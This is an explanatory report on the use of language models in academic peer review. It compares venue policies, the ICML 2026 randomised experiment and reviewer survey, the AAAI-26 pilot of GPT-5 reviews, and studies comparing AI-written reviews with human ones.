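# Language models in academic peer review: risks to the institution and possible fixes

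## What is peer review for, and where can a language model enter it?

In peer review, researchers judge the work of others in their field before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. Large language models (LLMs, or just models) are systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini that read and write text. They can now do much of a reviewer's work: summarise a manuscript, list its weaknesses, draft a review and score the paper. Many reviewers use them, with permission or against the rules, and a few journals and conferences have started to commission model-written reviews.

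Most of the large studies of language models in peer review come from machine-learning conferences. In many sciences a conference talk counts for little, but in computer science, as Kim, Deng and colleagues explain in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a conference is a final place of publication for full papers, and a leading one can be at least as prestigious as a journal. ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR are large machine-learning conferences, and AAAI covers artificial intelligence more broadly. Their organisers often run experiments on their own reviewing, which is why so much of the evidence comes from them.

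### One paper, two routes

To submit a paper to ICML 2026, authors upload an anonymous PDF by a fixed deadline. The conference received more than 24,000 submissions, nearly four times as many as in 2023. Before anyone assesses a paper's science, the organisers may reject it for breaking the rules, which researchers call a desk rejection. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), a conference with a similar procedure, gives typical grounds such as shrunken margins, too many pages, or a phrase that reveals who the authors are. Authors and reviewers also declare conflicts of interest, such as a shared employer or a joint paper in the last three years. Software then helps match papers to reviewers based on what each reviewer has published.

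The chairs recruit some of the reviewers. Others are reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review papers in return for having their own reviewed. Each reviewer writes down a paper's strengths and weaknesses, scores it, and rates their own confidence. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss, and some change their scores. An area chair, the senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, weighs all this and recommends a decision. ICML had 1,728 area chairs in 2026, each handling about 14 papers. Above them, 251 senior area chairs discussed the borderline cases, and four program chairs oversaw the whole process. The conference accepted 26.6% of submissions.

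At a journal, an editor reads the same paper first and can decline it without review. Otherwise the editor has to find willing reviewers. The founders of the planned Alignment journal, in an overview of reviewing tools, cite a survey in which 75% of editors called finding reviewers the hardest part of their job. The reviewers' reports go to the authors, who usually revise the paper itself and send it back, sometimes to new reviewers. This takes several months, and Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) write in *The present and future of peer review* that the full cycle of rejection and revision sometimes takes years. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) compared ICLR with the journal *Nature Communications* and found that human reviews averaged 454 words at the conference and 550 at the journal, where reviewers write running prose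 and give no score.

A journal editor has the same role as a conference area chair, but has more time, and the journal doesn't have thousands of decisions due at once. Conference reviewers have several papers to review by one deadline and a form to fill in. They are probably more tempted than journal reviewers to hand some of that work to a model, so findings from conferences may not fully apply to journals.

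### What the process is supposed to achieve

Peer review serves at least four purposes, but people tend to argue about it as if it served only one.

Reviewers look for errors, but their record is poor. Aczel and colleagues report that 18% of statistical results in psychology journals were wrongly reported, and that inconsistent p-values affected the conclusion in about one case in eight. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw.

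They also advise authors, whose paper may improve even if the venue rejects it. They help to allocate scarce places. ICML accepts just over a quarter of its submissions, so a paper with no mistakes can still be rejected because someone found others more interesting. And they certify work to outsiders who cannot judge it themselves, including hiring committees and, increasingly, companies that count top conference papers in performance reviews. Predatory journals, which charge a fee and do little or no reviewing, show how much authors value this certification. Aczel and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8,000 such journals published nearly half a million articles in 2014.

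The distinction matters for models because the harm a bad comment does depends on whether it is used to advise an author or to select papers. An author can ignore a mistaken suggestion and lose only ten minutes. If an area chair relies on the same suggestion to choose between two borderline papers, one of them can be rejected because of the mistake. A model could therefore give useful advice or catch errors well and still be bad at judging which paper deserves the last slot.

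### Why a review is hard to check

Most of what reviewers write has no right answer yet, so comparing reviews with right answers can't settle how good a reviewer is, human or model. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) drew ten criteria from thirteen sets of reviewing guidelines and sorted them by whether anyone can establish the truth at the time of the decision.

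| Can anyone establish the truth at decision time? | Criteria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Largely | Completeness of reporting | Omissions show in the manuscript itself |
| In part | Soundness, adequacy of methods, coverage of the literature, reproducibility, ethics | Some problems are visible, but others depend on expertise and time or come to light after publication |
| No | Novelty, significance, fit with the venue, clarity | The answer depends on later events, on how one frames the field, or on the reader |

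Sorting the criteria by the evidence available does not imply that any of them is mechanical. The placement of clarity is debatable, since a reader who gets lost has some direct evidence that the paper is unclear, but the broad pattern seems right. A reviewer can see from the paper that a sample size is missing, but might need a week to find a gap in a proof. The importance of a result depends on what people do with it over the next ten years.

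An expert might write "The novelty is limited" after a day's thought, a rival might write it to keep a competitor out, and a tired reviewer might write it after reading only the abstract. The area chair cannot easily tell which of these has happened, because even an honest judgement of novelty has no fixed answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the system depends partly on trust in reviewers' conduct. A language model can also write this sentence, and it will look the same as one written by a reviewer.

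Software can at least separate the two kinds of comment. *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) had several models label comments on 500 ICLR 2026 papers as either checking what a paper does or judging why it matters. The models agreed well with one another on this split, with a kappa above 0.75 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Finer labels still needed human oversight. The labels also don't show whether a judgement of importance is a good one.

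### How much reviewers disagreed before models arrived

Even if we cannot check reviewers' judgments against the truth, we can check whether reviewers agree. In 2014 the program chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly chose 170 of the conference's 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two separate committees. They divided the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors replied to each committee, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it.

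*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the outcome for the 166 papers that finished the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or about 26%, of which the first committee accepted 21 and the second accepted 22. Two committees choosing at random with the conference's usual acceptance rate would disagree on roughly 36%.

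The 74% agreement rate is mostly due to the high rejection rate. A committee that rejected everything would have agreed with the first committee on 123 of the 166 papers, exactly as many as the real second committee did. The same caveat applies to reports that a model "matches human decisions" three times in four. It is more informative that each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other had accepted. That estimate is uncertain because so few papers were involved, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to 62%.

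NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 duplicated papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% for random decisions, and that one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. The conference had grown roughly fivefold since the first experiment, but the randomness of its decisions had barely changed. The same analysis suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

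Where does the disagreement come from? Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality all reviewers see in the paper + the reviewer's general harshness + the reviewer's private opinion of this paper

Fitted to about 6,000 scores from 2014, the model gave variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 for the three parts. After correcting for harshness, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that the other reviewers do not share. Two reviewers' scores for the same paper should therefore correlate at about 0.5, or 0.46 without the correction. Agreement at journals seems, if anything, lower. Aczel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers of the same manuscript was 0.34. It was no higher in the natural sciences than in the humanities, and no higher in the 2000s than in the 1970s.

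Reviewers also had trouble predicting which papers would matter. Among papers accepted in 2014, scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later (0.05). Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22), and the most cited of these had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Citations measure attention as much as merit, but these results suggest that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

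Cortes and Lawrence warn that a tool which makes reviews more consistent does not necessarily improve them. A conference that accepted papers by counting their references would be perfectly consistent, but its decisions would be useless. They also argue that if some errors are inevitable, it may be better for reviewers to make different ones, because otherwise the same kind of good paper is rejected every time. Today, a rejected author can try another venue and may well meet reviewers with other blind spots.

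### From polishing to deciding

A model can enter this process at several points, and it helps to put them in order of how much the human hands over.

The smallest role for a model is polishing, in which a reviewer writes the review and the model improves the wording. The reviewer has done the thinking and answers for the result. A larger role is helping the reviewer understand the paper by explaining a proof, summarising a section or finding related work. The criticisms are still the reviewer's own, but they rest partly on the model's reading, and the reviewer may never see a flaw that the summary leaves out. The manuscript also has to go into the model, which raises the question of confidentiality. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share anything about a submission with "unsanctioned LLMs". In 2026, ICML allowed reviewers to share some papers with a model, provided that the tool did not train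 on the data and stored it only for a limited time.

After that, a reviewer can ask the model for criticisms. Even the more permissive of the ICML organisers' two policies stopped just before this point. Reviewers could not ask a model to name strengths and weaknesses, suggest key points, propose questions for the authors or outline the review. A reviewer who picks three objections from a model's list of ten has exercised some judgement, but only over objections the model produced. A review is assisted if a human used a model for any part of the work and signed the result, but generated if the criticisms and the text both come from the model, whoever signs it.

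For all of these uses, ICML holds reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, including anything the model made up. But a reviewer who submits a generated review did not come up with its criticisms and may not be able to defend them when the authors reply.

In an official AI review, the venue commissions the model and labels the result. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues describe the largest case so far in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a pilot in which all 22,977 papers under full review at AAAI-26 received an AI review. According to the instructions AAAI sent to reviewers, the AI review was added to two human reviews in the first phase, carried no rating or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewer. *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, was more cautious and tried models as extra reviewers only on clinical trials its editors already expected to accept. No reviewer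 signs an official AI review. The organisers are responsible for choosing and setting up the model, and the area chair or editor is responsible for how much weight the review gets.

Scoring and deciding come last. A model's score directly affects acceptance, where a wrong judgement does the most damage and is hardest to prove wrong. Responsibility is also least clear here, because a program chair can formally approve thousands of model decisions, but probably no one could give them all much thought. Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which a model rates a paper based on a human's written critique and the chair still decides.

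That proposal gives the model a different role, supervising the reviewer. In an assisted review the human checks the model's output and can discard it, whereas a supervising model checks the human's review, and its influence depends on how its findings are used. ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for computational linguistics, tried a mild version in its May 2026 cycle with REVAS, a tool that comments on human reviews. *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes the comments as suggestions only, since a flagged review may be fine and an unflagged one may be bad. A venue could go further and show the flags to area chairs, or let the model discount reviews it rates as poorly supported. Either step would let the model influence the decision on a paper it never reviewed.

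Supervision may also be easier than reviewing. In a 2025 proposal summarised by the Alignment journal's founders, Allen-Zhu and Xu rank the tasks, from hardest to easiest, as writing a paper, reviewing it, auditing the review, and arbitrating once both sides have made their case. They think current models can already arbitrate reliably. This is plausible for factual disputes, since a model can find a comparison that a reviewer wrongly says is missing. It is much less clear what a model could do when a reviewer and an author disagree about whether the result is important.

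## What do the rules allow, and what do reviewers do?

How much of this work a reviewer may hand to a model depends on who asked for the review. In a 2023 notice, *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research, barred its grant reviewers from handing over any of it. The journal publisher Elsevier last updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* in June 2026. The non-profit publisher PLOS applies its *Ethical Publishing Practice* to all its journals. The ICLR conference has a *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*; a meta-review is an area chair's summary and recommendation. The table compares these four policies with the rules of three other conference organisers, roughly from strictest to loosest.

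| Whose rule | What a reviewer may use a model for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, 2023 | Nothing, whether analysing an application or writing the critique | None, as there is no permitted use |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Nothing, outside an experiment on certain papers | In the experiment, only the conference's own tool |
| PLOS | Editing or translating the reviewer's own comments; finding published work | No manuscript content in the tool; disclosure of the tool, its use and how the reviewer checked the output |
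| Elsevier | Improving a report's language and structure; background literature searches | Private tools only, and no manuscript content even there; disclosure |
| ACL Rolling Review | Help with understanding, including tools that check proofs | No confidential text in services that may keep and use it |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Understanding the paper and related work; polishing | The manuscript may go into a tool that does not train on it and limits storage |
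| ICLR | Help with writing, with no list of forbidden tasks | Disclosure; the reviewer also hands in their own unaided assessment and the full exchange with the model |

Kim and colleagues found a similar range when they surveyed the policies of computer-science conferences and some general journals for 2025 and 2026. The computer-vision conferences CVPR and ECCV banned models outright in 2026, while *Nature* and *PNAS* allowed help with language. COLM, a conference on language models, listed no forbidden uses and relied on disclosure. Journals tend to be strict. According to *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (Hoch, 2025), *Science* forbids generative AI in reviewing altogether. IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, lets reviewers use models for language editing and translation but warns that it may disregard a review if the reviewer goes further.

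The rules are changing quickly and in different directions. Elsevier seems to have loosened its own. Unsoed's *Generative AI Policies*, on an Indonesian university's journal site, still contains what looks like an earlier Elsevier text (it names Elsevier), which told reviewers not to put their reports into an AI tool even to improve the language. ICML went from a complete ban in 2025 to a choice of two policies in 2026. ICLR has tightened its rules. For its 2026 conference, it asked reviewers who used a model to disclose it and take responsibility for the result, and then had to respond to complaints about poor model-written reviews. Its current policy also requires an unaided assessment, which senior area chairs and program chairs can compare with the final review but authors never see. A large mismatch counts as misrepresentation and can lead to the desk rejection of all the reviewer's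 own papers. A reviewer could have a model write the "unaided" version too, which ICLR forbids but would have to detect.

Some journals let reviewers polish their comments with a language model but forbid them to share manuscript content with it. This is hard to follow because almost any useful comment reveals something about the manuscript. "The control group in the second experiment is too small" reveals that there is a second experiment with a control group. PLOS allows copyediting only for comments that contain no summary of the manuscript and nothing else confidential about it. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026), a guide for Elsevier's reviewers, allows them to ask a tool to tighten or reorganise their comments but forbids sharing any text, data, figures or findings from the paper. Read literally, this lets reviewers polish little more than courtesies, so many who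 think they are following the rule are probably breaking it.

### Confidentiality, consent and responsibility

Authors may generally use models to write papers, but reviewers face tighter limits. The simplest explanation is that reviewers handle other people's unpublished work. PLOS warns that a tool may absorb an uploaded manuscript into its training data and later reproduce parts of it for other users, who could then reuse the ideas before anyone has vetted them. NIH says, in a notice quoted by SSTI, an organisation that reports on US science policy, that nobody can guarantee where the data will go. ISCA, a computer-architecture conference, adds in its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* that committee members have always had to destroy their copies of submissions, which is difficult to enforce once a model provider holds one.

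People disagree about whether private tools solve the confidentiality problem. The ICML organisers thought so, but conceded that their definition of a private tool was "an oversimplification". ACM, the computing society behind many conferences, lets reviewers use enterprise tools that promise confidentiality. Elsevier disagrees, arguing that using even a private tool means sharing unpublished research with a third party. Taken strictly, that objection would also apply to a reviewer's email provider. Publishers use such tools themselves. PLOS may upload submissions to web-based tools for its own checks, and Elsevier gives its editors AI tools inside its editorial system.

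Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, defends the difference by saying that a publisher can run its tools in an environment it controls. This is reasonable, but it means the objection is to reviewers choosing the tool. If the venue supplied a secure tool, confidentiality would no longer be much of a reason to keep models out of reviewing. NeurIPS has already built one for its experiment, and Panda quotes Elsevier's head of generative AI policy saying the company is working on AI support for reviewers in its own systems.

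Consent is a separate matter, because authors might object to a model reading their paper even if nothing leaked. Elsevier and PLOS don't ask authors, since their rules keep manuscripts out of reviewers' tools. ICML let authors insist on the conservative policy. NeurIPS required consent from both the reviewer and the authors for its 2026 experiment. Offering authors a choice seems worthwhile, since they bear most of the harm from a careless review and the choice is little trouble for the venue. Still, one can argue that authors have no claim to a veto, as they don't get to choose their reviewers or tell them how to read.

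Every venue in the table that permits some use of models holds the reviewer responsible for the review, and the penalties can be heavy. ACL Rolling Review treats submitting a generated review as highly irresponsible conduct, which can make a reviewer ineligible to submit their own work in the next cycle. PLOS may notify the reviewer's institution. If the problem emerges after publication, PLOS may also correct or retract the article, even if nothing is wrong with it.

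Better technology does the least to answer the argument about responsibility. Even if a model ran on the reviewer's laptop, so that it leaked nothing, and the authors had agreed to its use, the reviewer could still sign criticisms they had never thought through. PLOS says that assessing a submission must fundamentally be a human task, partly because the reviewer has to weigh it against other knowledge in the field.

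### The ICML 2026 experiment

The ICML organisers ran an experiment to find out whether the choice of rule affects what happens to papers. It covered the 23,918 main-track papers among the 24,661 submissions. The other 743 were position papers, which argue for a view about the field, and all their reviewers worked under a ban.

Authors could require the conservative policy or accept either one, but they could not insist on the permissive policy. If they required the conservative policy, every co-author reviewing for the conference had to be willing to work under it too, so nobody could demand model-free reviews while refusing to write them. Kim and colleagues report that authors required it for 7,041 papers (29.4%) and accepted either policy for the remaining 16,877 (70.6%).

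Of the 16,824 reviewers the organisers asked, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% the permissive one, and 49.9% were happy with either. Each reviewer then worked under one policy for all their papers. A paper under the conservative policy had only reviewers working under that policy, but a paper under the permissive policy could have reviewers from both groups.

The researchers randomised twice, without overriding anyone's stated requirement. To compare papers, they took the 16,877 whose authors accepted either policy, moved a random 10% (1,686) to the conservative policy and left the other 15,191 under the permissive one. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved and 26.5% of the rest. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgement was also similar, at 3.57 and 3.55 out of 5.

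The smaller group had fewer than 1,700 papers, so the half-point gap in acceptance has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect on decisions but not a small one. The contrast was also weaker than "ban against permission" suggests. Based on the totals that Kim and colleagues give, only about six in ten reviews of permissive-policy papers came from reviewers under that policy. However, they found similar outcomes regardless of the share of such reviewers on a paper.

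Reviews written under the permissive policy averaged 3,633 characters, about 7% longer than the 3,383 for papers moved to the conservative policy. Area chairs also rated the permissive-policy reviews slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5 that corrects for how strict each area chair is. Length alone probably explains part of that gap, which halved to 0.04 when the researchers adjusted for it. They also cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding anything useful.

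In the other randomisation, the researchers took reviewers who were happy with either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. They put 1,008 under the conservative policy and 912 under the permissive policy. They then looked at the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, to compare the groups on the same papers.

| Permissive minus conservative, same paper | Average difference | 95% interval |
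|---|---|---|
| Score (1 to 6) | 0.002 | −0.067 to 0.071 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 0.004 | −0.064 to 0.072 |
| Length in characters | 199 | 44 to 354 |
| Area chair's quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.007 | −0.112 to 0.097 |

Reviews under the permissive policy were again longer, by about 5.5%, but showed no gain in rated quality. Only 560 papers had ratings under both policies, so the estimate is rough. Still, the evidence that limited model use improves reviews is a very small gain in one of two comparisons. The reviewers in this comparison may also differ from reviewers in general, for instance in seniority or field, because people with strong feelings about models had already chosen a policy.

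### What reviewers said they had done

In July 2026, after decisions were released, the researchers ran an anonymous survey and received 1,486 responses, 1,311 of them from reviewers. Of the reviewers, 50.5% said they had used a language model. Among those who reported working under the conservative policy, 22.5% (165 of 732) said they had used one despite the ban. Among those under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% (155 of 425) reported at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade.

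These two rates measure different things, so they don't show that the permissive policy produced more cheating. Under the ban, any use is a violation, including fixing the grammar of one's own sentences. The 36.5% covers only the tasks that the permissive policy reserved for humans. Under that policy, 24.2% of reviewers had brainstormed feedback or questions with a model, 16.2% had used one to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% had asked it for strengths or weaknesses.

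If reviewers answered honestly, at most 22.5% of those under the ban handed over any of these tasks, well below 36.5%. So the ban may have limited the kind of use that organisers worry about most, even though many reviewers broke it. Part of the gap must come from self-selection, since reviewers who wanted to use models had asked for the permissive policy.

Many reviewers also used models in ways the permissive policy didn't mention. Under that policy, 40.7% had a model check technical correctness, and 22.8% had one expand their notes into full text. The policy doesn't make clear whether checking a proof counts as "understanding the paper" or "critique", and respondents often said they were unsure where the line fell. They also blamed heavy workloads and lack of time. One admitted to having been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", which suggests that a model can affect the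 decision even when it only assists.

Among reviewers who used a model, 76.3% said it had saved them time and 76.2% said it had improved their reviews, but area chairs in the experiment saw an improvement of 0.08 points or none. Either the ratings don't capture the gains, or reviewers overestimate them. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which people overestimated the benefits of using AI. The time savings may well be real, in which case a permissive policy would make reviewing faster but not noticeably better. Organizers of an overloaded conference might gladly accept that.

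The ban influenced reviewers who take rules seriously. Of the reviewers who avoided models and explained why, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy. Others distrusted the output or wanted to reach their own view first, and 11.8% thought that people should do the reviewing however good models become. Several respondents complained that an unenforceable ban punishes honest reviewers who comply and does nothing about the rest. Others argued that if small permissions always expand, only a complete ban makes sense.

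Respondents were fairly comfortable with help from models in editing, understanding and related work, but much less comfortable letting a model judge originality or significance. A small majority (53.9%) supported a pilot of official AI reviews, either for authors who opt in or for every submission, while 29.9% opposed any use and the rest were unsure.

Only a small minority of the conference's nearly 18,000 reviewers answered the survey, and the organisers excluded anyone they had caught breaking the ban. Winners of the conference's top reviewing award made up 41% of the reviewers who answered a question about awards but only 25% of all reviewers. Correcting for this changed the two violation rates only slightly, to 23.3% and 35.9%, but the correction can't account for people who skipped the survey because they had broken the rules. Reviewers at a machine-learning conference may also use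 models more readily than historians or surgeons, though people elsewhere break rules on AI too. Kim and colleagues cite a study with 48,340 respondents in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy.

### A policy is not the same as a reviewer's behaviour

The experiment assigned rules to reviewers, but many ignored them. It therefore measures the effect of announcing one policy instead of another at a conference where people comply about as well as they did at ICML. An organiser choosing a policy needs to know that effect, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a reviewer actually uses a model.

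The size of the problem depends on how much the policy changed behaviour, and the two available measures differ widely. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a text detector. It classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, and 35.4% among those assigned to the permissive policy. Detectors make mistakes, but if these figures are right, the policy changed the behaviour of only about 13 reviewers in 100. In the survey, reported use was 22.5% under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy, a difference of 69 in 100.

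If the policy can affect scores only by changing whether a reviewer uses a model, any effect on the average score must come from the reviewers whose behaviour changed. The comparison of reviewers on the same paper has a margin of error of about 0.07 points. If 13% of reviewers changed their behaviour, model use could have raised or lowered their scores by about half a point on the six-point scale (0.07 / 0.13) without the experiment detecting it. If 69% did, an undetected effect could be at most about a tenth of a point.

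The truth is probably somewhere in between. A detector can't detect that a reviewer asked a model to explain a proof and then wrote the review by hand, and a survey misses people who don't want to admit using a model. The survey's groups were also not random. So the near-zero result is good evidence that ICML's choice of policy hardly affected scores, but weaker evidence that using a model doesn't affect them.

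The randomisation did not cover area chairs' use of models. ICML gave area chairs no specific guidance on models, and 46.9% of those who answered the survey had used one for their duties. Of those who described how, 45.8% had used it to pull together the views of several reviewers. This could affect decisions on papers in both groups alike, so a comparison between the groups would not show it.

NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to avoid some of these problems. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a participating reviewer to work unaided, to use the conference's own model with minimal guidance, or to use it with more structured guidance. They log everything the reviewer and the model write to each other, and area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The experiment therefore records both what reviewers were allowed to do and what they did with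 the model, although the logs can't capture a reviewer's use of other tools, such as ChatGPT.

### The AI Review Lottery

Before the ICML experiment, the best-known study of this question, *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona et al., 2024), had found that assisted reviews do raise scores. Using a text detector, the researchers estimated that reviewers had used a model for at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews. When an assisted and an unassisted review gave the same paper different scores, the assisted review gave the higher one in 53.4% of pairs. Among matched papers close to the acceptance threshold, those with an assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted.

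Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. People who use a model might be more junior, more rushed or further from their field than those who don't, and any of these could make them reluctant to give a low score. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of using a model from the generosity of the reviewers who choose to use one. Random assignment at ICML avoided this problem, because generous reviewers were equally likely to be assigned to either policy.

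The two studies also looked at different behaviour. A detector mostly picks out reviews with a lot of model-written text, and some of those at ICLR were probably generated reviews. ICML's permissive policy mainly added polishing and help with reading. Pasting in a model's opinion would plausibly change a reviewer's score, while having the model correct their English would not. The models had also changed since the ICLR 2024 reviews were written in late 2023.

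The results may not conflict much. A split of 53 to 47 is small, and ICML's comparison could have missed an effect of that size because reviewers who ignored their policy diluted it. The 4.9-point gain in acceptance is harder to reconcile with ICML's result, but it applies to borderline papers and would shrink if averaged over all 16,877 papers in the ICML comparison.

Later observational studies have also had to account for authors' use of models. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML to test whether model-assisted reviews rate model-assisted papers differently from other papers. If they do, a study of the reviews alone could mistake leniency towards assisted papers for general leniency.

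The randomised experiment is clearly the better evidence for an organiser choosing between ICML's two policies. Scores and acceptance rates hardly changed, which suggests that the choice should depend on reviewers' time, authors' wishes and confidentiality. Neither study examined whether the criticisms in the assisted reviews were correct.

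## How good are reviews written by models?

To test whether a model's criticisms are correct, researchers need reviews that the model wrote by itself. Authors, editors, outside scientists and other models have judged such reviews. Researchers have also planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviews mentioned. Results since 2025 range from a model that beat well-paid experts in almost every comparison to a pair of models that missed seven of every eight planted errors.

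### The AAAI-26 pilot

In autumn 2025 Biswas and colleagues generated the official AI reviews for all 22,977 papers in the AAAI-26 pilot. They used OpenAI's GPT-5, finished in less than a day and spent under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. Earlier research had shown that simply asking a model to review a paper gives poor results, so they split the job into steps:

1. Software turned each PDF into text with readable equations and tables. GPT-5 received both versions, because in early trials it misread mathematical notation when it had only the PDF.
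2. GPT-5 examined the paper in five stages, each of which built on the findings of the ones before. They covered the story (whether the paper fills a real gap and its evidence supports the main claim), the presentation, the evaluations, the correctness of proofs and algorithms, and the significance of the work. For evaluations and correctness the model could run Python code, for instance to test a formula. For significance it could search the web for related work, limited to published papers.
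3. GPT-5 combined the findings into a draft, reread the draft against the paper to flag unsupported claims and mistakes, and revised it.
4. A second OpenAI model, o4-mini, screened the finished reviews for offensive or biased language, clues to the authors' identities and missing sections. The organisers read every review it flagged.

The final human check barely covered the science. The screening model never received the papers, so it could flag an insult but not a false claim about a proof. The organisers had also inspected output from the first 30% of papers before running the rest, but nobody verified individual criticisms. The organisers did check the 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews and found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

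Afterwards, authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one human or AI review. They rated statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria. The largest gaps were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). The human reviews scored better on the other three, as respondents thought the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors of their own (0.22) and include wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). These results are compatible, since a reviewer who raises more objections will tend to make more valid points and more mistakes.

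Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed it had overlooked something a human would likely have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

Some features of the pilot probably helped the AI reviews. They gave no scores, whereas an author may resent a human reviewer who gave a low one. The bioinformatician Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, points out that authors also did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point. Authors filled in 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, so the pooled averages partly compare authors with reviewers. When Biswas and colleagues looked at the two groups separately, the preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors.

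### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

The AAAI survey compared AI reviews with the human reviews a very large conference could get. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used a much stronger human baseline. Its 124 papers and 134 human reviews, from 2019 to 2026, came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives faculty comments on a draft before they submit it to a journal. The papers included statistical, mathematical and purely qualitative work. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are well paid to read the whole anonymous manuscript and write at least a page and a half. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

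Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions. In one, it had the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. In the other, it had instructions written for a model, plus web search, which it used about 12 times per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the human and AI reviews in a blind comparison, first overall and then in up to seven areas such as methods, framing and sources. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it came out ahead both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

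King and Worthington report that their judge preferred the AI review to the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the area. When they also gave the judge the full manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that three former editors of leading journals compared ten random pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

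A model may favor AI reviews only because of how they are written. To test for this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and, separately, compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews still came out ahead in both tests. These tests control for wording and length but not for content. Two models could both favor a certain kind of criticism, such as a thorough list of fixable problems, regardless of style.

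Using editors partly addresses that worry, but Li objects that they hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. Without a close reading, an editor can see that a review is clear and specific, but can't easily see that it missed the paper's most important flaw. Ten pairs is also a small sample, even with three editors looking at each.

King and Worthington did not measure whether the authors' revisions made the papers better, or what would happen if journals in general switched to AI reviews. Their result also doesn't apply to decisions about which papers to publish, since rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to dwell on whether a paper suits a particular journal. Within those limits, it strongly suggests that a 2026 model can write advice that experienced readers prefer to advice from paid experts.

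### Specialists and authors as judges

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to what Li asks for. In the study, 45 scientists judged 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on these ratings, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer. The comparison was demanding because an editor can't know in advance which reviewer will turn out best.

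The lead disappears when one compares whole reviews. Carnegie Mellon University, where part of the team works, reports on the project's website that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers. This may be because the best human reviews contain one or two comments that matter much more than the rest, and averaging over individual criticisms hides their importance.

Two 2026 comparisons at medical journals, both summarised by King and Worthington, had conflicting results. At *BMJ Open*, Rajakumar and colleagues compared human reports on 119 articles with ChatGPT's and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points. At a cardiology journal, Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who or what had written them. The editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on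 five of seven criteria. ChatGPT has run on many models, so the name alone gives little idea of how strong the reviewer was.
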